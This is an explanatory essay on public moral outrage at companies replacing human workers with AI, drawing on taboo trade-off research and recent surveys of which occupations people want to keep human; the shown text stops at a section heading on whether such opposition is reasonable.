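# Moral Outrage at Replacing Human Workers with AI, and How It Shapes the Rules and Habits of Deployment

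## Sacred values and taboo trade-offs: the theory and what it predicts

Moral outrage at AI replacement is anger at a company for handing its employees' work to an AI system, combined with the judgment that doing so was wrong. Some of the people who feel it are dismissed workers or customers, but others have no personal stake. They think badly of the managers who made the decision and want them punished through lost business, a strike, a new law or the loss of their own jobs. Replacement here means that AI does a job's core tasks instead of a person, while assistance means that AI only helps a person do the job.

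The simplest explanation of the anger is that replacement hurts people and bystanders object to the harm. Another possibility, which psychologists have studied since the 1990s, is that people hold certain things to be beyond price and get angry at anyone who prices them. That research began with organ sales, votes and children's lives, and it is not clear that it applies to jobs.

Suppose a company that runs a telephone line for bereaved people replaces its ten counsellors with a conversational AI system and saves $600,000 a year. People might object because the counsellors have lost their income, because callers may get worse help, because the owners keep the money, or because they think a grieving person deserves another person and the company put a price on that. Severance pay partly addresses the complaint about income, good evidence that callers are helped as well as before addresses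 the complaint about quality, and lower fees address the complaint about the owners. None of these addresses the objection that the company should never have weighed human comfort against $600,000.

### Values that people refuse to price

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) provides the standard definition of a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members will not compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. Sacred values need not be religious; racial equality can be sacred to a liberal, and individual autonomy to a libertarian. The definition concerns what people profess, and Tetlock and his colleagues acknowledge that people's actual choices may contradict what they profess.

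The theory distinguishes three kinds of trade-off. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, such as money against a house. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another. The theory holds that people respond to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage, which consists of harsh judgments of the decision-maker's character, anger or contempt, and a wish to punish. That wish extends to people who fail to punish the offender.

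Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, argue that merely comparing two things can offend people when it breaks the rules of a relationship. On their account, people organise their dealings with one another on four basic models. In communal sharing, the members of a group hold something in common and nobody keeps count. Authority ranking puts people in an order of precedence. Equality matching covers taking turns and one person, one vote. Market pricing works by ratios, as wages and prices do. Trades within a single model are easy. People get angry when someone applies one model to a thing that belongs to another, and angriest when someone brings market pricing into a communal relationship. There, Fiske and Tetlock write, "to compare is to destroy." A parent who can name the sum for which she would sell her child has shown that she does not understand what a parent is, even if nobody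 ever offers it.

This account is awkward to apply to work because employment is already a form of market pricing. The bereavement line paid its counsellors and presumably haggled over their salaries, so replacing them with a cheaper alternative looks like a routine trade-off, like changing a supplier. For the theory to apply, observers must hold sacred some value other than the job itself, such as the belief that a person should attend to grief, or that an employer owes its staff loyalty regardless of what it could save by replacing them. Some work plausibly carries such a value, but a great deal of work probably does not.

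Fiske and Tetlock also stress that cultures set the rules for which model applies where, that these rules are unclear in borderline cases, and that people settle new cases by analogy with familiar ones. AI replacement is a new case, so people who liken it to introducing a mechanical loom will reach a different verdict on the same facts from those who liken it to selling a family heirloom.

### Two experiments

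Tetlock and his co-authors first tested whether markets in sacred things provoke outrage. Between 1991 and 1994 they recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups, from libertarians to Marxists, and sorted 90 into four ideologically consistent groups: 12 libertarians, 34 liberals, 30 conservatives and 14 socialists. The students judged five routine purchases, including food, a house, and the services of a cleaner, doctor or lawyer. They also judged nine taboo ones, including body parts for transplant, votes, adoption rights for orphans, and paying someone to serve one's prison sentence. On seven-point scales they rated whether society should ban each deal, how much it angered them, and what they thought of anyone who would permit it.

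On a combined index of outrage, the taboo deals averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by markets in organs or babies. Socialists took more offence at the routine purchases than any other group, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying for doctors and lawyers. So what people consider taboo varies with ideology, and for some it includes parts of the ordinary labour market.

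The students could also engage in what the researchers call moral cleansing, acts by which people reaffirm a value after someone has threatened it. They could offer to volunteer against an invented ballot measure that would legalise the sale of adoption rights. Both liberals and conservatives offered more help when they read the list of taboo deals before the request (5.68 and 5.46 on the seven-point scale) than when the request came first (4.35 and 4.48). Reading about the deals was enough to increase their offers of help, even though the students had done nothing wrong themselves.

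The second experiment is more useful for thinking about companies because it concerns a manager with a budget. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who directs health care management at a large hospital. In the taboo versions, Robert could pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or spend the $1,000,000 on other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries for talented doctors. In the tragic versions, there was one liver for two dying boys, Johnny and a six-year-old. The versions also differed in which option Robert chose and in whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very hard and made it after much thought. Average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows:

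| What Robert chose | Easy and quick | Hard and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo choice: other hospital needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Taboo choice: Johnny's life | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Tragic choice: the other boy's life | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Tragic choice: Johnny's life | 4.43 | 3.05 |

In the tragic choice, participants thought better of Robert if he had agonised, and it made almost no difference which boy lived. In the taboo choice, they thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide. Even when he paid for the transplant, which nearly everyone thought was right, hesitation more than doubled the outrage, from 1.51 to 3.43. Participants most wanted to punish him, by dismissal or by ending a friendship, when he thought for a long time and then kept the money.

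The researchers argue that the delay reveals how the man sees the choice. Two children's lives can be weighed against each other, and a man who decides between them in a moment seems not to have grasped what he is deciding. But taking a long time to choose between a child's life and a million dollars means treating them as comparable when they are not, and each extra hour is evidence that he seriously considered choosing the money.

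The experiment cannot separate the effect of decision time from that of inner conflict, because the stories always paired an easy decision with a quick one. The $1,000,000 would have bought equipment and doctors, which also save lives, so participants could have read the taboo version as a tragic trade-off between Johnny and future patients. Evidently most did not, since the story emphasizes the money. This hints at how much people's reactions depend on how a trade-off is described.

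### Rules about acts, and limits on markets

Another group of psychologists reached a similar idea through cost-benefit analysis, where some respondents refuse to name any sum for, say, a lost forest. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, argue that values which resist trade-offs come from rules about actions rather than judgments about results. If so, people who hold such values should also think a small violation about as bad as a large one, care more about their own part in it than about the total damage, feel obliged to act, get angry at the thought of a trade, and deny through wishful thinking that any trade is necessary. Across five studies, these features tended to occur together. Lim and Baron found the same cluster among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, although the countries differed in which values people protected.

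This theory of rules explains some objections that otherwise look irrational. People who hold a protected value for forests say it is wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys them, even when the purchase has no effect on the forests. Similarly, someone might refuse to call an AI grief line while accepting that this won't bring the human counsellors back.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how absolute these values are by asking 50 students whether any benefit could justify each of 13 actions. On average, 57 per cent of the answers were flat refusals, and the figure was 80 per cent for exposing steel-mill workers to hazardous chemicals. When the interviewer asked for counterexamples, the students could think of them for about half of their refusals, but they withdrew only about a tenth of all refusals. In a follow-up, 50 people online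 could tick the conditions under which an action became acceptable. They ticked economic benefits in 11 per cent of cases and saving a human life in 30 per cent, roughly the gap one would expect between a taboo trade-off and a tragic one. In later experiments in the series, people voiced fewer absolute refusals when the harm was small or unlikely. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values give way under challenge, but their first experiment supports this only modestly, since about nine in ten refusals stood.

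Economists came to the subject because the same feelings affect which markets exist. Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, uses "repugnance" for third parties' aversion to a deal that the buyer and seller both want. In 1998 Californians voted by 60 to 40 per cent to stop restaurants from selling horse meat. The measure was not about food safety or cruelty, and killing a horse remained legal if the meat was not for people to eat. In a case closer to work, several French towns banned dwarf tossing, in which customers pay to throw a small person. A man who earned his living by being thrown took his challenge as far as the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that there was no work for dwarves in France and that "dignity consists in having a job." The committee ruled against him, accepting the ban as a protection of public order and human dignity.

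Roth also notices that people often object to a transaction because money is involved. They admire kidney donation but forbid kidney sales, and they came to accept the kidney exchanges that Roth helped design, in which two patients swap willing donors, because no money changes hands. If this carries over to AI, people should be less angry at a volunteer grief line that switched to software because nobody would take the night shift than at a company that did so to cut its payroll, even if the software and callers were identical.

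It is hard to predict what people will find repugnant, however. A market for bets on terrorist attacks collapsed in 2003 amid denunciations in the US Senate, while markets for bets on other events thrived. In the early 1800s, many people saw life insurance as a wager on death, and lending at interest was once widely condemned. Today's disgust at AI counsellors is therefore poor evidence of how people will feel in thirty years.

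Roth's clearest examples end in statutes, but public anger can also constrain a company where no statute does. Such a company is usually said to lack a social license, the informal public acceptance that an organization needs, beyond legal permission, to carry on an activity. The term comes from mining, where in the 1990s companies with valid government permits found that nearby communities could still halt a project by protest and blockade. The bereavement line has every legal permission it needs, but if callers hang up, hospitals stop handing out its number and staff elsewhere in the company resign, it has lost its social license.

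### What happens when scarcity bites

Nobody can honour every sacred value in full, because money spent on one can't be spent on another. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people who respond to a taboo trade with outrage will often accept the same trade once someone describes it as routine or tragic. For example, *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) summarises a survey about a fictional government that decides to spend less than planned on cleaning up a hazardous waste site. The clean-up will save 200 lives instead of 400, and the $100 million left over will go towards the deficit and lower taxes. Support ranged from 35 to 72 per cent depending on the wording. One phrase that raised support a great deal was an assurance that the government had concluded the decision was morally right, which gave respondents no new facts about lives or money.

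Decision-makers seem to know this. Fiske and Tetlock list ways officials avoid blame for trade-offs they cannot escape: they keep the two sides separate, obscure the trade-off, pass the decision to someone else, or postpone it. Fiske and Tetlock suspect that reasoning openly about the trade-off is the least effective strategy.

Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, point out that most of the research used low stakes, so people could profess absolute values without giving anything up. They argue that deference to sacred values must decline as stakes rise, because nobody has unlimited resources for every sacred cause. This argument rests more on scarcity than on measurement, but it applies directly to AI. The more money replacement saves, and the more the public benefits through lower prices or shorter queues, the more people give up by holding an absolute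 objection.

### Three rules for accepting replacement

"People won't trade it" could describe three different ways of deciding, which lead to different decisions once there are numbers. Let *s* be the yearly saving from replacement, *n* the number of jobs replaced, and *w* the value, in dollars a year, that an observer places on keeping a person in one job.

An observer with a large but finite weight accepts replacement if *s* > *w* × *n*. This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning by someone who cares a lot about human work.

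An observer who applies a fixed penalty *τ* to any taboo trade accepts if *s* > *w* × *n* + *τ*. The formula adapts the model of Chorus and his co-authors, in which an option's appeal is the weighted sum of its features plus a penalty term. The penalty applies only when the option makes something sacred worse and something ordinary better, so it applies to giving up lives to save money but not to giving up money to save lives.

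An observer with an absolute refusal accepts only if *n* = 0, whatever the value of *s*. In economic terms, the human role has infinite utility, an idea that Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt is coherent. Someone with two infinite values that conflict has no way to choose between them.

Suppose all three observers of the bereavement line set *w* at $50,000, and the observer with a penalty sets *τ* at $300,000. Suppose $30,000 of the $50,000 reflects a fear that callers will get worse help, and $20,000 a plain preference for a human voice. Good evidence that the software helps callers just as well removes the $30,000. The table gives the saving above which each observer accepts.

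| Observer's rule | Ten posts | One post | Ten posts, after proof that callers fare as well | Ten posts, if the saving pays for help to more callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite weight | $500,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Fixed penalty | $800,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Absolute refusal | never | never | never | the rule gives no answer |

The company saves $600,000. The observer with a finite weight accepts this at once. The observer with a penalty objects at first, but accepts it after seeing the evidence or learning that the money will pay to help more callers. Using the money this way turns a taboo trade into a tragic one, which removes the penalty. The observer with an absolute refusal objects whatever the evidence.

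The one-post column shows a cautious company that begins by replacing a single counsellor, saving $60,000. With a fixed penalty, this observer would require a saving of $350,000, or $320,000 with proof of equal quality. A small trial incurs the whole penalty for a tenth of the gain, so this observer would judge it worse, per dollar saved, than replacing all the counsellors. Baron and Leshner's finding that people relax when a violation is small suggests that real penalties are somewhat less rigid, and the effect disappears if people apply the penalty separately to each post.

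There is some evidence that people apply such a penalty. Chorus and his co-authors asked 99 Dutch car commuters to accept or reject 16 transport plans each. The plans moved car tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and road deaths by 5 a year, up or down in every combination, so some plans bought lower taxes or shorter journeys with other people's injuries. The estimated penalty was −0.44, compared with −0.57 for 20 more minutes of daily travel. That is sizeable, but the estimate only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test, and adding the penalty hardly improved the model's fit. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, have since found the penalty in two further Dutch experiments, on health insurance and organ transplants. In one of them, the estimated sum that people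 would pay to save one more patient was about 3.5 times higher in the standard model, which has no penalty, than in the model with one. Much of the value that people seemed to place on saving a patient was therefore aversion to the taboo trade-off itself. Some groups of respondents showed the penalty and others did not, so a single public may well contain all three of the observers in the table.

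### Four predictions for AI replacement

If observers treat replacing people with AI as a taboo trade-off, they should still oppose it after seeing proof of benefit. Opposition that a person says would remain even if the results were good is called consequence insensitivity. Respondents who do change their minds have a switching point, which is the smallest improvement at which they accept an option they first refused. The nearest precedent is a study of attitudes to markets in organs and adoption rights, which the economist Bryan Caplan recounts in Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*. In the study, 90 per cent of respondents opposed such markets, mostly because the rich would get the organs and babies and the poor would sell out of desperation. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income and that every other method had failed. About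 60 per cent still objected, so the concessions changed the minds of about a third of the objectors. A recent survey of the public covering 940 occupations examines how many opponents of AI would change their minds and how many would not, job by job.

The theory also predicts that people will condemn replacing workers with AI more than other decisions that cause equal harm. People judge the act as well as its harm, so two decisions that put the same ten counsellors out of work can be judged differently if only one violates a sacred value. Offshoring, the transfer of jobs to cheaper workers abroad, is a useful comparison because it still gives the work to a person. This prediction is the easiest of the four to refute, since it fails if people see both decisions as ordinary business or both as betrayals. Another difficulty is that paid work was already bought and sold, so people may not treat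 it as sacred.

Robert's hesitation leads to the prediction that merely proposing to replace workers with AI offends people. Anger should start when a company says it is considering AI, before anyone has lost a job, and some of it should remain even if the company decides against the change. Studying the savings at length and in view of others should increase the anger, so managers who commission a careful review may make matters worse. But employees may also be angry because a proposal to replace ten people hints at what managers may do next year, and they reasonably infer that their own jobs are at risk. Outrage among strangers with nothing to lose is therefore a better test of the theory.

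Finally, the same dismissals should provoke less anger when a company presents them as a rescue than when it presents them as a way to increase profit. A company that says it replaced its counsellors to raise its profit margin has described a taboo trade-off, while one that says the counselling line would otherwise have closed has described a tragic one. Similarly, Baron and Leshner report that some people who would not destroy a forest for economic gain would do so to prevent an economic loss. Companies therefore have a motive to present dismissals as a rescue.

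It is hard to explain why people would keep refusing to accept the replacement of workers despite proof that the software works, yet become less angry when the company words its reasons differently. Wording should not matter to an observer who refuses absolutely, or to one who places a finite weight on keeping human workers, because the outcomes are the same under any description. Only a penalty for crossing a moral line, which a new description can switch off, produces both reactions. If people in surveys are unmoved by evidence but easily moved by phrasing, that is a reason to think the penalty is real. The explanation a company gives for replacing people would then matter more than how well its software works.

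## Two surveys on whether better AI would change people's minds

People become more accepting of AI replacing workers when a researcher asks them to suppose that the AI does the job better than a person. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School reported this in an October 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, based on a survey of 2,357 American adults. They wanted to separate complaints about how well AI does a job, which should fade as the technology improves, from the conviction that giving it the job is wrong, which should persist.

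*Morally Repugnant AI?*, a seminar presentation by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), quotes the paper's description of its method. Each participant rated a random ten of 940 occupations, for 23,570 ratings in all. Participants saw each occupation's title and standard description from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of jobs. They then said whether AI, with its current capabilities, should help workers with the job's core tasks, and whether it should fully automate those tasks. Finally, they answered again while imagining AI that "can outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at a much lower cost.

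For AI as it stood in 2025, a majority of raters supported automating 30.0 per cent of the occupations, or about 280 jobs. For the imagined advanced AI, the figure was 58.3 per cent, or nearly 550 jobs. Both figures have a margin of error of about three points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Helping workers was far more popular than replacing them. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article based on Riley's account of the study, puts support for assistance at 94 per cent with current AI and nearly 96 per cent with advanced AI. The article describes these as shares of respondents, while the automation figures are shares of occupations, so the two sets of figures can't be directly compared.

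The automation figures count occupations, so they can make a change of opinion look bigger than it was. The 23,570 ratings cover 940 jobs, or about 25 ratings per job. If 12 of 25 people would automate a job with today's AI and 14 would do so with better AI, the job gains majority support even though only two people have changed their minds. The near-doubling could come from small shifts in many jobs that began close to the halfway mark.

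The second scenario also changed two things at once, since the imagined AI was both better and cheaper. According to the theory of taboo trade-offs, these should have different effects, because cutting payroll offends people in a way that improving service does not. Friis and Riley's respondents may have changed their answers because of the better quality and despite the savings, or because they like low prices, and the survey design makes it impossible to tell which. They also answered the same question twice, with only the description of the AI changed, which may have hinted that their answers should change.

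### The jobs that people want to keep human

Friis and Riley measured repugnance by asking respondents how much they agreed with seven statements about each job. One was that the job should stay "off-limits to machines" even if AI improves enormously, and another was that finding AI at work in the job would feel like a betrayal. They averaged each respondent's answers into a score from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point, then averaged the scores of everyone who had rated the job. They classify a job as off-limits if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval around its average is above 4, and as permissible if the whole interval is below 4. If the interval straddles 4, they call the public ambivalent.

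About 12 per cent of occupations, some 113 jobs, were classed as off-limits. With only about 25 raters per job, the rule is strict. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.6, which is plausible for a seven-point scale, the interval extends about 0.6 either side of the average, and a job needs an average of roughly 4.6 to qualify. A job that people find mildly repugnant to automate, with an average of 4.3, would be classed as ambivalent. Ten times as many raters would shrink the interval to about 0.2 either side and move many ambivalent jobs into one of the other groups. So 12 per cent is nearer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

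*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post on the paper, lists the scores at the two ends of the scale.

| Most repugnant to automate | Score (1–7) | Least repugnant to automate | Score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
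| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Friis and Riley describe the protected jobs mainly in terms of care, therapy and spiritual leadership, which fits most of the list. Judges and athletes fit less well. People don't go to a hearing officer for comfort, and their objection to an AI in that role is probably that a person should answer for the ruling. Athletes fit even less well, since a machine that runs faster than a sprinter has not done the sprinter's job better. Respondents were not simply protecting educated professions, because biostatisticians are among the least protected jobs, along with switchboard operators.

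Many jobs fall between refusal and acceptance. About 42 per cent of occupations lacked majority support even for AI that was better and much cheaper. If none of the off-limits jobs won a majority, that leaves about 30 per cent of occupations, or 280 jobs, where most raters withheld support but did not clearly find automation repugnant. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* gives nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers as examples of jobs where technical advances alone did not win people over. Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations resistance comes from doubts about performance, but those doubts cannot easily explain why respondents would still object after accepting that the AI performs better. Some raters may not have believed in the imagined AI, particularly at a reactor. Others may care about the workers' incomes, or may value keeping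 a person in the job more than the unspecified savings, though larger savings might have changed their minds.

Friis and Riley also put the occupations on a grid, with AI's present capability at the job on one axis and the public's repugnance on the other. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where Friis works, describes two regions of the grid where capability and opinion don't match. In "moral friction zones", AI can already do much of the work but people reject it, as with school psychologists and fraud examiners. In "latent zones", people would accept AI but it cannot yet do the work, as with cashiers and conveyor operators. Capability changes quickly and opinion may not, so a repugnant job that AI cannot do today will move into the friction zone as AI improves, even if nobody's view of it changes. Companies will then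 have to decide whether to use AI for it.

The occupations that the public resists automating also tend to pay more and employ disproportionately White and female workers. Friis and Riley warn that if public resistance saves jobs, it may reinforce economic and racial inequality while partly offsetting gender inequality. Their participants rated a title and a description of each job, so the pattern need not come from a wish to protect one group of workers. It also has exceptions. Childcare workers are second on the list of protected occupations but are among the worst paid in the country. The warning also depends on the untested assumption that disapproval in a questionnaire translates into saved jobs.

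### Automating tasks and replacing a person

Friis and Riley asked about automating "core tasks", not about a particular employee who would lose a salary, and that wording may matter a good deal. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate 100 uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with each participant rating 12 uses. The selection below covers work and the services that people provide.

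| Use of AI | Average acceptability (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Helping with daily office tasks | 5.88 |
| Detecting fraud in financial transactions | 5.60 |
| Taking on roles that people find tedious or unfulfilling | 5.40 |
| Handling customer service with no human involved | 5.12 |
| Giving emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 |
| Giving classroom lectures, as a robot, instead of a human teacher | 3.72 |
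| Replacing a human worker because the AI is more efficient | 3.68 |
| Serving as a person's main psychologist | 3.14 |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 |
| Caring for children, as a robot | 1.89 |

People rate customer service without human involvement as fairly acceptable, at 5.12. When the question mentions a human worker whom the company replaces for efficiency's sake, the rating falls to 3.68, just below neutral. The two items describe much the same business decision, since call-centre staff are an obvious example of such workers. But the wording may account for only part of the 1.44-point gap, because customer service bots were also the use that participants had met most often, and familiarity goes with acceptance throughout the data. The public has agreed that software may do the tasks in 58 per cent of occupations, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that it has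 agreed to mass dismissals in them.

An average of 3.68 is also far from outrage. Respondents rated replacing a worker for efficiency about the same as AI that issues traffic tickets automatically (3.70), and well above AI that makes hiring decisions without human review (2.73). The evidence here suggests unease about replacing workers in general, with strong reactions limited to particular kinds of work, above all childcare.

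Fraud work shows that people's moral views of AI can depend on whether they are judging a job or a task. Friis and Riley place fraud examiners among the occupations where AI meets moral resistance, while Eriksson and colleagues find that detecting fraud is one of the most acceptable uses of AI. Fraud examiners look for odd transactions, but they may also question people and recommend charges against them. Downes and her co-authors argue that people judge the use of AI task by task. They interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of generative AI, and found that the interviewees sorted tasks by rules of thumb. One lecturer would use it to get the key points for a lecture but would not let it write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution." If people judge replacement in the same way, an occupation's score combines tasks they would gladly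 hand over with one or two they would not, and the mix depends on which task comes to mind when they read the job title.

Eriksson and colleagues also tried to work out where acceptability comes from. Before rating a use, participants ticked whether it was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability. The share of people who ticked each quality predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in acceptability across the 100 uses. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 per cent, so something besides a tally of harms and gains is at work. For the 40 organisational uses, the published coefficients give

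acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability.

For replacing a worker, the shares were 0.35 for risk, 0.63 for benefit, 0.21 for dishonesty, 0.40 for unnaturalness and 0.44 for reduced accountability. From these, the formula predicts a rating of about 4.05. Unnaturalness lowers the prediction most, by 1.05 points, while risk lowers it by only 0.57. People rated the replacement 3.68, somewhat less acceptable than predicted. One possible reason is that none of the five qualities covers harm to the worker, though a gap of 0.37 on a single item is weak evidence.

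### Opponents whom no benefit would move

Friis and Riley classified jobs, while a group of psychologists including Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht has tried to classify people by asking those who oppose AI whether anything could change their minds. Their preprint, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports four studies. The first compared moral language in news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024 with that in headlines about genetically modified food and vaccines, which have long faced moral opposition. A summary by the research team, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, puts the corpus at 69,890 headlines. AI's score was similar to those of the other two technologies but slightly higher, and it rose most sharply in the weeks after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. However, headlines reflect what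 editors publish, and a moral headline may come from a story that quotes a single angry critic.

The surveys of representative samples of Americans measure public opinion more directly. Opposition ranged from 6 to 44 per cent across the uses of AI they covered. Most opponents showed consequence insensitivity, meaning they said that proof of benefit would not change their minds. They also tended to think that a little of the practice was as bad as a lot of it, and that it was wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs. Baron and Spranca found the first two traits together in people with protected values. If most opponents of each use were insensitive to consequences, then more than 3 per cent of the public would oppose the least controversial use whatever its benefits, and more than 22 per cent would oppose the most controversial.

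The four main uses studied were art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, and most of them are not clear cases of replacement. A publisher that generates a cover illustration may have done without an illustrator, but a person who makes pictures for fun has not. Legal AI may replace a lawyer or help one. A general-purpose chatbot replaces no particular worker, and a romantic companion replaces no worker at all. According to an earlier abstract of the same paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for chatbots. The finding therefore bears on paid work only for art and legal AI, and even there the evidence is about views of the technology, not of employers who replace workers with it.

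The researchers also used structural equation modelling, a statistical method, to find how few underlying traits could account for the correlations among people's answers. A model with a single trait fitted best. People who moralised AI art tended to moralise legal AI and AI companions as well. The researchers interpreted this as a general moral sentiment about AI that people have before they weigh each use.

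This is compatible with the very large gap Friis and Riley found between clergy and file clerks, because jobs differ sharply in the average resistance they provoke, even though some people resist AI more than others whatever the job. Eriksson and colleagues found that 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual judgments came from systematic differences between uses, so differences between people could also account for much of it. Even when the public would hand a job over to AI, a company will have some customers who object on principle, and their objection may have little to do with the job.

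A general moral feeling could cause the single trait, but so could a general belief about the world, such as that the firms selling AI cannot be trusted, or that their products fail in ways buyers discover too late. Someone with that belief would oppose AI in art, law and romance alike, but evidence could in principle overturn the belief.

In the last study, the researchers returned to earlier participants 75 and 573 days after their surveys and gave them a task in which using AI would have been to their advantage. AI use was 42 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in the earlier moralisation score. This is the best evidence that people act on the views they gave in the surveys, since they gave up an advantage long afterwards. But refusing to use AI oneself is a milder act than boycotting a company or backing a law, and the study did not measure those.

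### How firm are the refusals?

In both surveys people answered questions about imaginary technology, and their answers had no consequences for them. Friis and Riley did not ask whether respondents would accept AI in their own occupation, and people may feel differently about being replaced themselves than about a stranger being replaced. Riley says that it is easy to be accommodating about a hypothetical and that people may be less comfortable "when it actually starts happening". Eriksson and colleagues have some evidence to the contrary, since people in their data with more personal experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, with a modest correlation of 0.22. But people who like AI are also more likely to try it, and using a chatbot is a different experience from losing a job to one.

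Stated refusals have their own weakness, because people may not have thought about them for long. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* quotes Baron and Leshner's view that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". It suggests that some absolutes are exaggerated moral rules, which people state because they have not imagined cases in which breaking the rule would be acceptable. However, Baron and Leshner's students kept most of their refusals after thinking of counterexamples, so the exercise revealed the exaggeration but mostly did not correct it.

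Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked people to name the exception themselves and got very different results from Oldemburgo de Mello and her co-authors. They gave 197 people short descriptions of AI systems. Half judged five professional roles, and the other half judged five personal health services. Participants said whether each system should be developed and why, then completed a sentence naming a condition that would reverse their decision. The average answers imply that about 38 per cent wanted an AI elementary school teacher, 52 per cent an AI lawyer, 63 per cent an AI telemarketer and 83 per cent AI technical support. Reasons based on a rule rather than on results were most common for the teacher, at 30 per cent, followed by the lawyer at 22 per cent. One participant wrote of the teacher that "a human touch is 100% necessary."

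Almost every participant nevertheless named a condition for switching, whereas most opponents in the preprint on moralisation said that nothing would change their minds. The form of the question probably explains much of the difference. People asked whether they would still object if AI proved beneficial are likely to state a principle, while a half-finished sentence encourages them to imagine a condition and is awkward to leave blank. The conditions are also less of a concession than they look. One participant would accept AI in interviews for government benefits if it only read and screened applications and made no decisions. AI would then be assisting workers, so accepting it leaves the objection to replacement intact.

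Some switches went the other way, from support to opposition, and one is close to a textbook taboo trade-off. A participant who supported the AI teacher would have turned against it if the purpose "was to replace teachers with the ai to save money," even though the software would be the same. People do seem to think about replacement when the system has a job title. For the professional roles as a group, participants cited effects on society, such as lost jobs, as a condition for switching slightly more often than how well the system worked (50.6 against 46.4 per cent). For the health services, they cited performance more often.

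### A trial that measures where people switch

Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered a trial in May 2026, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, that deals with several of these problems. They offer people benefits in measured steps and record the point at which each person changes their mind, instead of asking whether benefits could ever change it. They planned for 1,500 American adults, each randomly assigned to one of four scenarios. Half consider autonomous weapons and half AI judges. Within each half, the AI either acts alone or works under a human who can authorise or override every decision.

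Participants first choose between the present human system and an AI system that produces equal results, which isolates any preference for human decision-makers. They then learn that the AI is 1 per cent better on one dimension, then 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent better. Those who still refuse at 30 per cent are offered 40, 50, 75 and finally 100 per cent. The improvement at which a person accepts the AI is their switching point, and anyone who refuses every improvement is a never-switcher. For the judges, Chan and Kurtis run this procedure separately for public safety, equal treatment across groups, and cost, then ask how much of one a person would give up for more of another.

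The trial has a separate sequence for cost, so it can separate the improvements that Friis and Riley offered as a bundle. Someone who puts a finite weight on human judgment should give way on every dimension if the improvement is large enough, while someone who refuses absolutely should never give way on any. Someone who penalises taboo trades might accept an AI judge that treats defendants 20 per cent more equally but refuse one that halves the cost of the courts. Chan and Kurtis plan to test for this third pattern directly by comparing the share of people who never switch on cost with the share who never switch on the other dimensions.

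They also try to attach real consequences to the answers. They have committed $100 to a group that campaigns against AI in the participant's scenario, such as Stop Killer Robots, and a participant can cancel, halve, keep, raise or double the gift. Keeping it earns a bonus of $0.75, and cancelling or doubling it earns nothing. But only one participant's choice takes effect. With 1,500 people in the trial, the expected cost of giving up the whole bonus is a twentieth of a cent, so the task is a very weak test of sincerity. They promise to send policymakers a letter summarising the results, which gives people another reason to answer carefully.

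The choice of scenarios limits what the trial can show about companies, since no employer replaces staff with an autonomous weapon in the relevant sense. The AI judge is a closer case, and a useful one because hearing officers scored 5.62 on Friis and Riley's scale, well inside their off-limits group. If a large share of people accept an AI judge after a 10 or 20 per cent improvement in fairness, then "off-limits" describes a first reaction more than a fixed boundary. Friis and Riley's label would gain support from a harder test than their own if most people remain never-switchers at 100 per cent. Chan and Kurtis planned to collect the answers between 15 and 29 May 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

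### Whether such opposition is reasonable

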